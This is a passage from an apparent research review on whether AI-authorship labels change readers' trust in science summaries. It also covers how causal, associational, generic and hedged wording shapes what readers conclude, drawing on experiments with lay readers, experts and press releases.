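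The prompt that participants liked best could make causal overstatement more likely. It asked GPT-4o for key findings, definitions and implications, and told it to leave out the papers' methods and results sections. Readers would learn from the methods section that the researchers had only observed people's exposure. The request for implications also resembles the prompt about real-world significance that led every model Isch and colleagues tested to make more unhedged causal claims.

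A summary could meet the participants' requests without overstating the evidence. For example, it could say: "People with more exposure to these chemicals were more likely to have high blood pressure. This study cannot show that the chemicals were the cause, but it gives communities near sources of pollution a reason to ask for more research."

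## How believing that an AI wrote the text changes ratings

Readers in most of these experiments were not told whether a person or a model had written the summary. Journals that use AI may decide to tell their readers. Ratings can then depend on who wrote the text, who readers think wrote it, and how it is labeled, which do not always match. Readers may overlook a label or disbelieve it. Without one, they may guess wrongly, as Markowitz's participants did when they mistook GPT-4's summaries for human work.

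### Separating the text from its label

Suppose researchers have two summaries of the breakfast survey, one written by a human and one by an AI. For each summary, they tell some readers that a scientist wrote it and others that an AI did. Here are invented averages for how much readers trust the summary, on a seven-point scale.

| | Label names a scientist | Label names an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written summary | 5.0 | 4.6 |
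| AI-written summary | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The AI-written summary scores 0.3 points higher than the human-written one under either label, and the AI label lowers either summary's score by 0.4 points. With only truthful labels, the researchers would have compared 5.0 for the human summary with 4.9 for the AI summary and concluded that AI authorship made almost no difference. Showing each summary under both labels separates the two effects, but it doesn't show who readers believed wrote the summary, so researchers still have to ask them.

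Keenan and colleagues used this crossed design for their blog posts about food-policy research. Their AI label stated that researchers had used AI to generate the content, reviewed and edited it, and took full responsibility for it. On its own, this label had no significant effect on readers' ratings of post quality. Truthfully labelled human-written posts scored highest, followed by truthfully labelled AI-written posts, and AI-written posts labelled as human-written scored lowest. Truthful labelling therefore seemed to cancel out the AI posts' small disadvantage, though on the main measures the evidence for this met only the loose standard of p < 0.1.

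Keenan and colleagues suggest that readers dislike being unsure who wrote something, and that disclosure removes the doubt. This makes the lowest-scoring group hard to explain, because its label plainly credited humans. Those readers could have been unsure only if they doubted the label. Neither the text nor the label reliably changed whether people intended to share the post or look up the studies it cited.

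### Experts who guessed and experts who knew

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues examined text, label and belief together in *LLM or Human?*, but with experts instead of lay readers. Of their 69 participants, 53 had recently submitted or reviewed a machine-learning paper and 16 worked at the same technology company as the researchers. Over 80% had a doctorate or were studying for one.

The team used 150 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT, so people had almost certainly written the original abstracts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model far weaker than current ones, wrote a new abstract from the rest of each paper. It also edited the original abstract to make a third version. All three versions were meant for other researchers rather than lay readers. Each participant rated one abstract of each kind, each from a different paper. The team told about half the participants how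 each abstract was written, and the others had to guess.

| Actual source | Guessed AI-written | Guessed human-written | Guessed AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 3 | 20 | 10 |
| Human-written | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| AI-edited | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Participants guessed authorship correctly 35 out of 98 times (36%), about what chance would produce with three options. They took 20 of the 33 AI-written abstracts for purely human work, yet reported moderate confidence in their guesses. They often relied on misleading signs. One participant thought a well-educated researcher had written an AI-written abstract because it was so clear, and another attributed a human-written abstract to an AI because of its complicated phrases.

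The paper also reports that participants suspected some AI involvement in all three kinds of abstract. However, the average answers for this question ranged from 1.30 to 1.79 on a scale from 0 to 4. Unless the team rescaled the answers, these averages are below the midpoint, which suggests that participants thought AI involvement was fairly unlikely.

To measure trust, the team averaged agreement with six statements, including "The abstract is trustworthy" and "Based on the abstract, I trust the research". The scale runs from −2 to 2, and 0 is neutral.

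| Estimated trust | Participants guessed the source | Participants knew the source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 | +0.55 |
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 | +0.40 |
| AI-written | 0.51 | 0.54 | +0.03 |

Trust was higher with disclosure for all three kinds of abstract, but the significance tests don't establish as much as the paper concludes. They compare each estimate only with zero, and all three estimates were significantly positive when participants knew the source, while none was when they guessed. The paper reports no direct test of whether trust differed between the kinds of abstract, or between participants who knew the source and those who guessed. The order of 0.83, 0.78 and 0.54 could therefore be due to chance. For AI-written abstracts, the claim that disclosure raised trust depends on an increase of 0.03 points that moved the estimate past the threshold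 for significance.

There is better evidence that disclosure affected which abstract people preferred. After rating one version, participants saw all three versions for the same paper and picked a favourite. Those who knew the sources chose the AI-edited abstract 55% of the time, while those who were guessing had no reliable preference. Both groups chose between the same kinds of text, so the idea of a person and a model working together probably appealed to those who knew the sources more than the prose itself did.

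Participants' beliefs about who wrote the abstracts had a less clear role. Among those who guessed, trust did not vary reliably with the guess. Abstracts they thought were human-written got reliably positive ratings for clarity, comprehensiveness, engagement and conciseness, while those they thought were AI-written got them only for clarity and comprehensiveness. But participants guessed "AI-written" only ten times, and the guesses were not randomly assigned. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could decide an abstract was human-written because it was good. They nevertheless state in their paper's abstract that beliefs about AI involvement "significantly shape" evaluations, a causal claim based on a correlation.

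Being asked to guess may have lowered trust. In their comments, participants who had to guess looked for giveaway phrases and errors, whereas those who knew the source wrote more about the evidence and how well the abstract communicated it. Ordinary readers rarely have to guess. In an experiment with personal emails described by the University of Michigan, people who were told nothing about the author judged the sender as favourably as people who were told that a human had written the message. If Akpinar's experiment had included a third group that was neither informed nor asked to guess, that group might have been as trusting as the informed one.

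### Experiments in which disclosure lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann reached the opposite conclusion in *The transparency dilemma*. In all 13 of its experiments, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had over 5,000 participants in total. It also reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use.

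Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of legitimacy, because people see AI use as a departure from how the work should be done. People expect a professor to read the essays, but they may care less about who shortens an abstract, so the effect could be smaller for lay summaries. The effect was absent in an experiment from *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, where players who received a message from another player trusted the sender no less when the message came with a disclosure of AI help.

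Research on science journalism has found smaller effects than Schilke and Reimann did. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes four experiments from before the release of ChatGPT. Participants read an article about the spread of wolves in Germany and were told that either an AI or a human journalist had written it, using the same sources. In the first three experiments, which used human-written articles, participants found the articles slightly more credible when told that a journalist had written them, but the difference was not significant.

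The fourth experiment was larger, with 734 participants, enough to detect a modest effect, and used an article by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. *The Effects of Assumed AI vs. Human Authorship* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2024) reports that participants found the article less credible when the label named an AI as the author (d = 0.36), and rated the author as less credible (d = 0.24) and less intelligent (d = 0.41). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader who saw the human label would, about 60% of the time, find the article more credible than one who saw the AI label. Lermann Henestrosa's overall conclusion that the stated author makes little difference therefore fits the first three experiments better than the fourth.

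The article's writing style affected ratings more consistently than its stated author did. In the first three experiments, readers rated the article as less credible when it used emotional and judgemental wording, whether the label named an AI or a journalist.

### Many lay readers miss the label

*Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent test with lay readers. In it, 774 German adults each read one of three short ChatGPT texts about diets, supplements or snacks, which a nutrition scientist had checked for accuracy. For about half the participants, a line below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The others saw no source. The texts answered common nutrition questions rather than summarising a particular study.

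| Average rating (1 to 7) | AI label | No label | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the text | 5.21 | 5.38 | 0.061 |
| How understandable it was | 5.61 | 5.66 | 0.604 |
| Intention to act on it | 4.38 | 4.47 | 0.409 |
| Willingness to share it | 3.65 | 3.61 | 0.731 |

None of the differences was significant, though a small loss of trust remains possible. The difference in trust became significant (p = 0.030) when the team added back 54 people who had said their answers should not be used.

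Of the 383 participants who saw a text with a label, only 159 said afterwards that the text had named a source, and only 135 could say that the source was ChatGPT or an AI. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to remember the label. Participants also wrote a message telling a friend what they had learned, and 17 of the 569 messages mentioned AI. Many readers of a lay summary may therefore miss its label, and almost everyone who hears about the research from them may not learn that AI was involved.

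Participants who noticed the source were less willing to share the text than those who missed it (3.34 versus 3.83), but their ratings of its trustworthiness were not reliably lower. Education and knowledge affected who noticed the source, so the difference in sharing may not be due to the label at all.

### What could reconcile the results

Professional norms may explain why Akpinar's experts responded well to disclosure. In a survey at the end of the experiment, 39% of them belonged to a group that liked AI but strongly supported disclosing its use, so they may have taken a label as a sign of honesty. Yang, Allen and colleagues similarly found that managers at a consulting firm could not tell which texts involved GPT but rated them higher when its use was disclosed.

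Familiarity with AI may reduce the loss of trust, but it probably doesn't eliminate it on its own, because Schilke and Reimann still found a loss among frequent users. In an exploratory analysis of small groups in Keenan's experiment, participants who had never used AI rated human-written posts about half a point lower, on a scale from 0 to 4, when the label credited AI.

The topic may matter as well. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (2024) combined 30 experiments and found that naming a machine as the author made news seem slightly less credible. According to Henestrosa, this was especially true for sociopolitical and environmental subjects. Wolves in Germany are both a sociopolitical and an environmental subject, whereas snacks and machine-learning methods are less divisive. A later review of 47 studies, *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*,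 found that effects on credibility were mostly absent or depended on the topic, the wording of the label and what people were rating.

The evidence conflicts on whether human checking prevents lower ratings. In Keenan's study, a label that promised human review did not significantly lower ratings. In one of Henestrosa's later experiments, a warning about AI's limitations lowered the author's credibility when the article was credited to AI alone, but not when readers were told that a human had checked and revised it. But Ober reports that in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell even when people said that a human had reviewed the AI's output.

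A detailed label can reduce trust more than a short one. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read political and lifestyle news that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. A one-line label did not reduce their trust. A longer label reduced both their trust and their willingness to subscribe, even though it said that a human had reviewed the article. It also listed the tasks that AI had performed, including drafting or fact-checking, which may have worried readers more than the mention of human review reassured them. About two thirds of the participants still preferred detailed labels.

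The size of an AI penalty depends on what the AI label is compared with. König and colleagues compared an AI label with no label, while Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle compared an AI with a human journalist. König and colleagues cite a study of vaccination texts in which naming an expert improved ratings compared with both an AI label and no label. Part of the gap between "written by AI" and "written by a journalist" may therefore come from readers rating the journalist higher, not the AI lower. König and colleagues' comparison is more useful for a journal adding labels to summaries that now have none.

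### Trust in the writer and belief in the claim

Schilke and Reimann measured trust in the person or organisation that used AI. A label can lower that trust without changing how readers judge the text. *LLM or Human?* cites an experiment by Rae in which people considered writers who used AI less qualified but trusted the quality of the text just as much. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review, similarly reports that revealing that an AI had written advice made the source seem less competent but did not change how people rated the advice's quality or whether they intended to use it.

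The closest test of whether a label affects belief comes from research on public policy messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four proposals, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants then read a GPT-4o message in favour of it and answered again. The message came with a label naming an expert AI model, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

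On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose only 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one (95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label changed the increase by 0.11 points, and the interval rules out a loss of more than 1.73 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Inattention might explain the results of König's experiment, but it can't explain these, because almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

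The result may not carry over to every kind of label or text. Calling the model an "expert" could have protected its credibility, and the researchers chose topics on which few people had firm opinions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI. However, Gallegos and colleagues measured how much people changed their minds, which is different from how persuasive they judged an argument to be.

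None of these experiments asked readers whether a study supported a causal claim. Someone who learns that an AI wrote "eating breakfast reduces stress" might trust the summary less but still believe that breakfast helps. A label could help indirectly if it led readers to the original paper. In Prajod's experiment, participants asked to see the source more often when an article was labelled, especially when the label was detailed. But they saw only a headline and a news organisation's logo, which would not tell the reader of a lay summary how the researchers had collected their data.

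A label may also make readers doubt accurate and inaccurate claims alike. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier study in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. A reader who responds this way would become more sceptical of both "people who ate breakfast felt less stressed" and "eating breakfast reduces stress", even though the survey supports the first.

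## How causal wording changes what readers conclude

Changing the verb, for example from "reduces" to "may reduce" or "is linked to", is the usual way to keep readers from mistaking a correlation for an effect, but it helps less than writers might expect. Many readers take even "associated with" to mean that one thing affects the other. In the main experiment on the question, about half of the people who read an abstract that described only an association retold it as cause and effect.

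### How readers rank the words

Sumner and colleagues graded the causal wording of press releases on a seven-level scale, but readers seem to make fewer distinctions. *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines* (Adams, Sumner and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which people rated or ranked headlines by how much one thing caused the other. Participants distinguished three groups of wordings, shown here with invented headlines about breakfast.

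| Group | Typical wordings | Breakfast headline |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | "makes", "increases" | "Eating breakfast reduces stress" |
| Can cause | "can make", "can increase" | "Eating breakfast can reduce stress" |
| Moderate cause | "might cause", "linked", "associated with" | "Eating breakfast might reduce stress" or "Eating breakfast is linked to lower stress" |

*How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) reports that 71 people scored headlines out of 100. Headlines like "Being breastfed makes children behave better" scored 75 or more, while versions with "is linked to" or "is associated with" scored around 50. Participants treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and scored them no higher than a plain correlation, although style guides treat "may" as the strongest of the three.

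Most readers therefore see little difference between "is linked to" and "may reduce", but a much bigger one between "may reduce" and "reduces". Careful writers are most likely to misuse "can", because it feels like a hedge but readers rank it as more strongly causal than "may" and "might". In a summary of the breakfast survey, readers would probably take "can help lower your stress" as a fairly firm causal claim.

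The score of 50 is harder to interpret because it is the middle of the scale. Some participants may have meant that the headline implied a moderate effect, and others that they couldn't tell.

Experts also read causation into cautious wording. In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022), 48 reviewers, over half with a background in epidemiology, examined 1,170 papers from 18 leading health journals. None of the papers was a randomised trial. The main word linking the supposed cause to the outcome was a form of "associate" in 45.7% of the abstracts and "cause" in only 0.8%. The reviewers still judged that about half of the abstracts moderately or strongly implied causation.

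Forty-seven of the reviewers also rated the connecting words on their own. Twenty-six of them, or 55% (95% confidence interval 41% to 69%), saw at least some causal implication in "associate". The implication was more common in full sentences, where 78.6% of those built around "associate" received a rating above "none". The reviewers came close to agreeing only on the word "cause".

These ratings set a low bar, since "weak" meant only that a sentence might imply causation. The reviewers had also volunteered for a project about causal language and may have been more alert to it than most readers. Yet after an hour of instruction, practice articles and group discussion, two reviewers working independently gave the same sentence the same rating on a four-point scale only 35% of the time.

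Readers also can't tell from the word "associated" what kind of study was done. Haber and colleagues also examined 105 abstracts of randomised trials, which can support causal claims, and "associate" was the most common connecting word there too. Readers who have seen it used for both kinds of study have little reason to take it as a warning against inferring cause.

### One abstract in four versions

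Isch and colleagues tested whether different wording, or a warning beside the original wording, changes what readers conclude. They recruited 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree and gave each one of the 28 abstracts also given to GPT-4.1. According to Silicon Canals, 216 people read the original with its causal wording, 240 the associational rewrite, 229 the original with the note about its cross-sectional design, and 202 the original with both the note and the AI-labelled feedback. A fifth, exploratory group of 218 people answered the same questions about their beliefs before and after reading an abstract.

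Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the study provided causal evidence. They summarised the findings in their own words, and software classified each summary as causal or not. They also answered an indirect question about belief, such as whether people's stress would change if they changed their breakfast habits. The results below come from the account in Silicon Canals and the paper's abstract, as quoted by Marginal Revolution. β is the estimated difference from the original version, given with its 95% confidence interval.

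| Version | Agreement that the study gave causal evidence | Readers' own summaries that were causal | Belief that changing the cause would change the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | 71.3% | Baseline |
| Original with note | β = −0.4 (−0.56 to −0.19) | 64.2% | No significant difference |
| Original with note and feedback | Significantly lower | 59.4% | No significant difference |
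| Associational rewrite | β = −0.3 (−0.43 to −0.07) | 49.6% | No significant difference |

When readers were asked directly whether the study gave causal evidence, all three changes made them more sceptical, with effects that Isch and colleagues call medium-sized. But average agreement stayed above the midpoint of the scale in every group, including people who had just read that the study could not establish causality. Those readers were not necessarily contradicting what they had read, because a correlation can count as some evidence of an effect without proving one. The question did not separate readers who thought the evidence was suggestive from those who thought it was conclusive.

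The associational rewrite had the largest effect on the readers' own summaries, although its estimated effect on the direct question was slightly smaller than the note's. On the summary measure, the note's reduction of 7 percentage points was not significant. A rough calculation that uses only the group sizes and ignores differences between abstracts puts the note's true effect between a fall of 16 points and a rise of 2, and the rewrite's between a fall of 30 points and a fall of 13.

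Only the feedback group's reduction was significant, but the two groups differed by just 4.8 points, which chance could easily produce. The results therefore don't show that feedback worked better than the note alone.

The note may have changed the ratings more clearly than the summaries because the two tasks draw on different parts of the text. A reader who has just seen a sentence about causality can use it to answer a question about causality. Someone asked what the study showed will look to the findings, which still had causal verbs in the note group. The rewrite removed those verbs, so participants who copied the abstract's wording copied associational wording. Part of the rewrite's advantage may therefore come from copying rather than better understanding. That would still matter in practice, since people who pass on research also tend to copy its wording.

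What people believe about the world can differ considerably from what they believe about a study. On the indirect question, none of the versions measurably changed whether participants thought that altering the cause would alter the outcome. This may be because reading an abstract shifted earlier beliefs only slightly in the exploratory group, which left little for a rewrite or a note to undo. Participants probably already had opinions about many of the topics, and one abstract is a weak reason to change them. Results from a single reading also can't show what happens when someone sees the same causal claim many times.

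On its web page, the University of Pennsylvania team summarises the experiment as showing that people were more likely to "believe findings were causal" when abstracts used causal phrasing. That summary fits the question about the study's evidence, but it would be misleading as a description of what participants believed about the causes themselves.

Another recent experiment also found that wording made little difference to which claims people accept. *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) describes research at Arizona State University into a poll about autism and Tylenol, a common painkiller. The poll had asked whether Tylenol use "increases the risk" of autism, and news reports often presented the answers as a belief that Tylenol causes it. The researchers compared agreement with three wordings: "increases risk", "causes" and "a mere link". They expected "a mere link" to get the most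 agreement and "causes" the least, since anyone who accepts a cause must also accept a link. Participants agreed with all three at similar rates, so few of them can have believed that Tylenol is linked to autism without causing it.

College graduates were the exception and agreed less often that Tylenol causes autism. Isch and colleagues tested only graduates. If graduates pay more attention to causal verbs, a rewrite might help the general public less. But Fradera reports that science education made no difference to how people scored headlines in the 2017 experiment. Both results can be right, because ranking the words in a headline is a different task from deciding whether to agree with a controversial claim.

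### Why associational text becomes a causal summary

Half of the people who read the rewritten abstracts gave a causal account of a text that made no causal claim. GPT-4.1 did so more often with the same texts. No experiment has yet established why the human readers did this, but several causes are plausible and could operate together.

One reason readers infer causation from correlational wording is the way people interpret ordinary language. Listeners assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. The most obvious reason to mention that breakfast and stress go together, for example, is that one affects the other. Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people draw such inferences with very little prompting. The causal direction they inferred depended on the phrase. Participants took "X is associated with an increased risk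 of Y" to mean that X causes Y, but they took the plainer "X is associated with Y" to mean that Y causes X.

If that pattern holds for the breakfast survey, readers would take "daily breakfast is associated with a lower risk of stress" to mean that breakfast protects people. They might instead take "daily breakfast is associated with low stress" to mean that calm people tend to eat breakfast. The survey cannot support this second inference, which is reverse causation, any better than the first, so an associational sentence can mislead readers in a direction its writer never considered.

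The rest of the text can also imply a cause. Researchers who find a correlation usually try to explain it by describing a possible mechanism or citing related work. *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer* tested how such explanations affect readers. In an early manuscript of the study, which Schachtman Law quotes, Myint, Leek and Jager report a randomised experiment in a large online data analysis course. Adding an explanation to the description of an analysis led to a 15.2% increase in readers interpreting the analysis as causal (95% confidence interval 12.8% to 17.5%), and the team replicated the finding in a second course. These readers had chosen to study data analysis, so they had at least some familiarity with statistics.

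Readers of lay summaries want to know why a finding might be true, but an explanation can suggest causation even when the finding is worded as an association. For example, a summary of a hypothetical survey might say, "People who ate breakfast every day felt less stressed. A morning meal may keep blood sugar steady, which can affect mood." The first sentence reports the survey fairly. The second doesn't mention stress, but together they suggest that eating breakfast reduces it. An editor who checked only the verb in the first sentence would miss this. The associational rewrites in Isch and colleagues' experiment kept the content of the abstracts, so any explanations or practical recommendations in them may have had the same effect.

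Short, active sentences also suit summaries. "Breakfast lowers stress" takes three words, while "people who ate breakfast more often also reported less stress" takes ten and requires the writer to remember which group did what. Some participants may have understood that the study was correlational and chosen the easier phrase, while others may have written what they already believed about the topic. To compare these explanations, researchers could ask people for a summary and then ask whether their own sentence means that one thing causes the other.

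The classification adds some uncertainty. A model coded the summaries using an updated version of the prompt that had earlier identified causal language in abstracts. Informal sentences by members of the public differ from abstracts, and verbs such as "helps" or "affects" are common in everyday speech. A model that treated all these verbs as causal would raise the percentages in every group, but it would be less likely to create the 22-point gap between the original and the rewrite.

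### From press release to news story

Most people learn about research secondhand, so it matters whether retellings keep its careful wording. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested this in a randomised trial with nine British press offices at journals, universities and funders. The offices sent in 312 press releases on health research shortly before publication. For each release, the researchers randomly chose whether to suggest one of two changes, both, or only an irrelevant synonym such as "drink" for "beverage".

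The first change matched the main claims to the evidence. Correlational studies got cautious wording, such as "may increase" or "is associated with", and experiments got "increases" or "can increase". The researchers treated "may" and "associated with" as equivalent because readers had done so in the 2017 headline experiments. The second change added a plain statement of whether the study design allowed a causal conclusion. Press officers could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The team then coded 2,257 resulting news stories without knowing which group each release belonged to.

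Adams and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. The intention-to-treat analysis compared releases by their randomly assigned group, regardless of whether press officers followed the suggestions. The as-treated analysis compared them by their final wording.

| News stories with | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Release had this feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
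| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| A statement about causality | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |

In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines was significant. It came mainly from the releases for which the team suggested both changes. For those releases, 62% of news headlines matched the evidence, compared with 49% to 52% in the other three groups. The trial was too small to test that combination properly.

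The differences are much larger in the as-treated columns, but as Adams and colleagues point out, those results are correlational. A cautious press release may have come from a cautious scientist who also spoke cautiously to journalists. A causal reading is still plausible because journalists read press releases and write from them. News stories also almost never included a statement about causality unless the release did, which is hard to explain otherwise.

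The randomised comparison was weak largely because press officers had already changed their habits. Even without a suggestion, about 82% of main claims in the final releases matched the evidence, compared with 91% with one. Explicit caveats appeared in over 30% of the drafts about observational research that offices submitted during the trial, up from under 10% of such releases in the two years before it. Offices accepted 60% of the suggestions for main claims and 41% of those for headlines.

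Cautious claims did not appear to reduce news coverage. Releases attracted news in 55% of cases whether or not the team had suggested matching the claims to the evidence, though the confidence interval allows for a drop of about nine percentage points. Releases that contained a statement about causality received coverage more often than those that did not (66% against 52%), but this comparison is again correlational.

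The trial measured what journalists wrote, not what their readers concluded. But like the participants in Isch and colleagues' experiment, the journalists read a text and then retold it. When a press release included a statement about causality, four out of five news stories left it out. Writers can easily omit a separate caveat, but if they drop the wording of the claim itself, they have to replace it.

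### Whether associational language is the right remedy

Some leading medical journals restrict causal language. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, *JAMA* allows it only for randomised controlled trials, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. In practice the restriction has loosened. Before the coronavirus pandemic, the *New England Journal* seldom published observational papers with specific causal conclusions about medical products or strategies, but such papers have since made up more than one in 20 of its original articles, according to *Publication of observational studies making claims of causation over time*. That paper recommends that editors and reviewers encourage wording that a study's methods can support.

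The case for cautious wording is that a causal reading can be wrong even when the data are genuine. Isch and colleagues open their paper with the example of hormone therapy. Data from the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen after the menopause to a lower risk of heart disease, but randomised trials later showed the opposite, with benefits limited to younger women. Their reader experiment directly supports using associational wording, which made people less likely to describe a correlation as an effect.

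Grosz and colleagues argue that banning causal words leaves the causal thinking in place and makes it harder to challenge. One of their examples is a study that followed 1,000 children to the age of 32. According to its title, childhood self-control "predicts" health, wealth and public safety. Yet the researchers adjusted for intelligence and social class, which makes most sense if they wanted to isolate an effect. They also called self-control "a clear target for intervention policy", but a policy to improve self-control would help only if self-control affects those outcomes.

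Researchers can imply a causal claim and then retreat from it when challenged. Grosz and colleagues compare this to a motte and bailey, a medieval castle with a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend and a bare tower that is easy to defend. For example, researchers might write that breakfast is "linked to" lower stress and then urge schools to serve it. If a critic answered that regular working hours at home could explain the pattern, the researchers could reply that they had only reported an association. If they had instead written "we think breakfast reduces stress, assuming that working hours do not explain the link", the critic would have a definite claim to challenge and a reason to measure working hours.

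Haber and colleagues found this mixture throughout health research. About a third of the abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5% of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the sentence reporting the finding did. Of the 390 papers that reviewers read in full, 80% discussed how the supposed cause might produce the outcome, but only 3.8% set out a formal causal model. About a quarter included a disclaimer about causality.

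Other experts also tend to drop a paper's caution when they cite it. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, "associated" was the most common linking word in the research behind diabetes guidelines, but it ranked fourth in the guidelines' statements, where "benefit" came first. Of those statements, 27.2% expressed causation more strongly than the studies they cited or did not align with them. The same problem occurred in 34.9% of cases between the statements and the recommendations. Some of these changes may be justified, because guideline writers can draw on more evidence than the one study they cite.

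In February 2026 the *BMJ* published guidance on *How and when to use causal and associational language* (2026). In the accompanying editorial, *Guiding causal inference research in general medical journals*, Feeney, Islam and Kurth (2026) note that most journals used to confine observational studies to associational language, but that this is changing. By their summary of the guidance, researchers should state whether their question is causal, then report the results so that readers can see both what the study was for and what it found.

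Associational wording reduces overstatement but doesn't eliminate it. Isch and colleagues gave comparable readers either a causal or an associational version of the same text, and the associational version produced far fewer causal summaries. Haber and colleagues conclude that avoiding causal language seems to add "little if any clarity", but their data don't quite support this, because their study didn't include such a comparison. Their expert reviewers read some causation into "associate" but ranked it well below "affect" and "prevent" in causal strength.

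Neither camp would accept "reduces" for the breakfast survey, so they are closer here than their slogans suggest. Grosz and colleagues oppose bold causal claims when there is substantial uncertainty. They ask researchers to define the effect they want to study, map the other factors that could produce the same pattern, choose a method that could isolate the effect, and check how far the answer depends on their assumptions. A single questionnaire about breakfast and stress could not isolate the effect.

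They disagree more sharply about observational studies with stronger designs. Grosz and colleagues, for instance, suggest studying self-control by comparing identical twins from the same family, because they share their genes and much of their upbringing. If the twin with more self-control as a child later turned out healthier, many of the usual alternative explanations would no longer apply. A rule that allowed only "associated with" would give this study the same verb as the breakfast questionnaire and hide a real difference in the evidence. Isch and colleagues studied only cross-sectional research, so their results can't settle how editors should treat such work.

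Lay readers complicate the argument for openness because, unlike researchers, they usually can't inspect a list of assumptions and object to one of them. Someone who reads a 150-word summary on a journal's website may remember only that scientists looked for an effect and found something.

A summary could state the causal question without claiming to have answered it: "The researchers wanted to know whether breakfast reduces stress. Adults who ate breakfast every day did feel less stressed, but they may also have had calmer mornings to begin with." This wording states the aim, reports only an association and gives readers a specific alternative explanation. It is unknown whether it would lead to fewer causal conclusions than "linked to" alone. Isch and colleagues attached their note only to abstracts that kept the original causal wording, and a general warning that a study cannot establish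 causality does not give readers another explanation.

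## How broad, past-tense and hedged wording changes credibility

AI-written summaries often turn a study's past-tense result into a general statement and sometimes drop its hedges. This would do more harm if the firmer wording made findings more believable. In the main experiment on the question, participants found general statements slightly more credible than hedged ones, but no more credible than the same findings in the past tense.

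### Scope and certainty

If the breakfast researchers had run a large, careful trial instead of a survey, and the group that ate breakfast had ended up less stressed, a causal verb would be fair. Summaries of the trial could still differ in how many people they apply the result to and how confidently they state it.

| Form | Sentence | Whom it covers | How certain it sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "Eating breakfast reduces stress." | People in general | Certain |
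| Past tense | "Eating breakfast reduced stress." | Strictly, only the people in the trial | Certain |
| Hedged with "might" | "Eating breakfast might reduce stress." | People in general | Possible |
| Hedged with "suggests" | "The study suggests that eating breakfast reduces stress." | People in general | One study points that way |

UC Santa Cruz (2019) quotes the developmental psychologist Maureen Callanan contrasting "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with "What 5-year-olds do".

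Generics are easy to misinterpret because they give no quantity. Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, describe earlier experiments with an invented animal, the lorch. People often accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" as true when fewer than half of lorches had them, but people who were given the sentence first inferred that over 90% did. A writer can therefore defend a generic with modest evidence while readers infer a much broader claim.

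Tense and hedges leave the causal verb in place, so neither turns a causal claim into an associational one.

### The same conclusions in three versions

For *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading journals, half in psychology and half in biomedicine. One was "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each conclusion had a generic, a past-tense and a hedged version. Participants saw every conclusion once, with six in each form, and rated it on three five-point scales:

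- breadth, from "only to the people studied" to "all people"
- credibility, from "not at all" to "extremely"
- impact, meaning how likely they were to read more about the finding, share it or use it in their thinking.

The analysis included 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The team also put the questions to two chatbots, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each, and counted each run as a participant.

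| Difference from the generic version | Breadth | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

All six differences were statistically significant, but with over 8,600 ratings, even tiny differences can be significant. A gain of 0.05 is equivalent to one rating in 20 rising by a point, and the loss of 0.14 for hedged conclusions is equivalent to about one rating in seven falling by a point.

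These averages also mix laypeople with experts and chatbots, who responded differently. A rough calculation from the published group differences suggests that the past tense barely changed laypeople's credibility ratings (about −0.02), but raised psychologists' ratings by about 0.1 and biomedical researchers' by about 0.2. Hedging lowered laypeople's ratings by about 0.15. Peters and colleagues conclude that the past tense "enhanced credibility", but the gain seems to have come mainly from the experts. For lay summaries, it matters more that the past tense didn't noticeably lower credibility.

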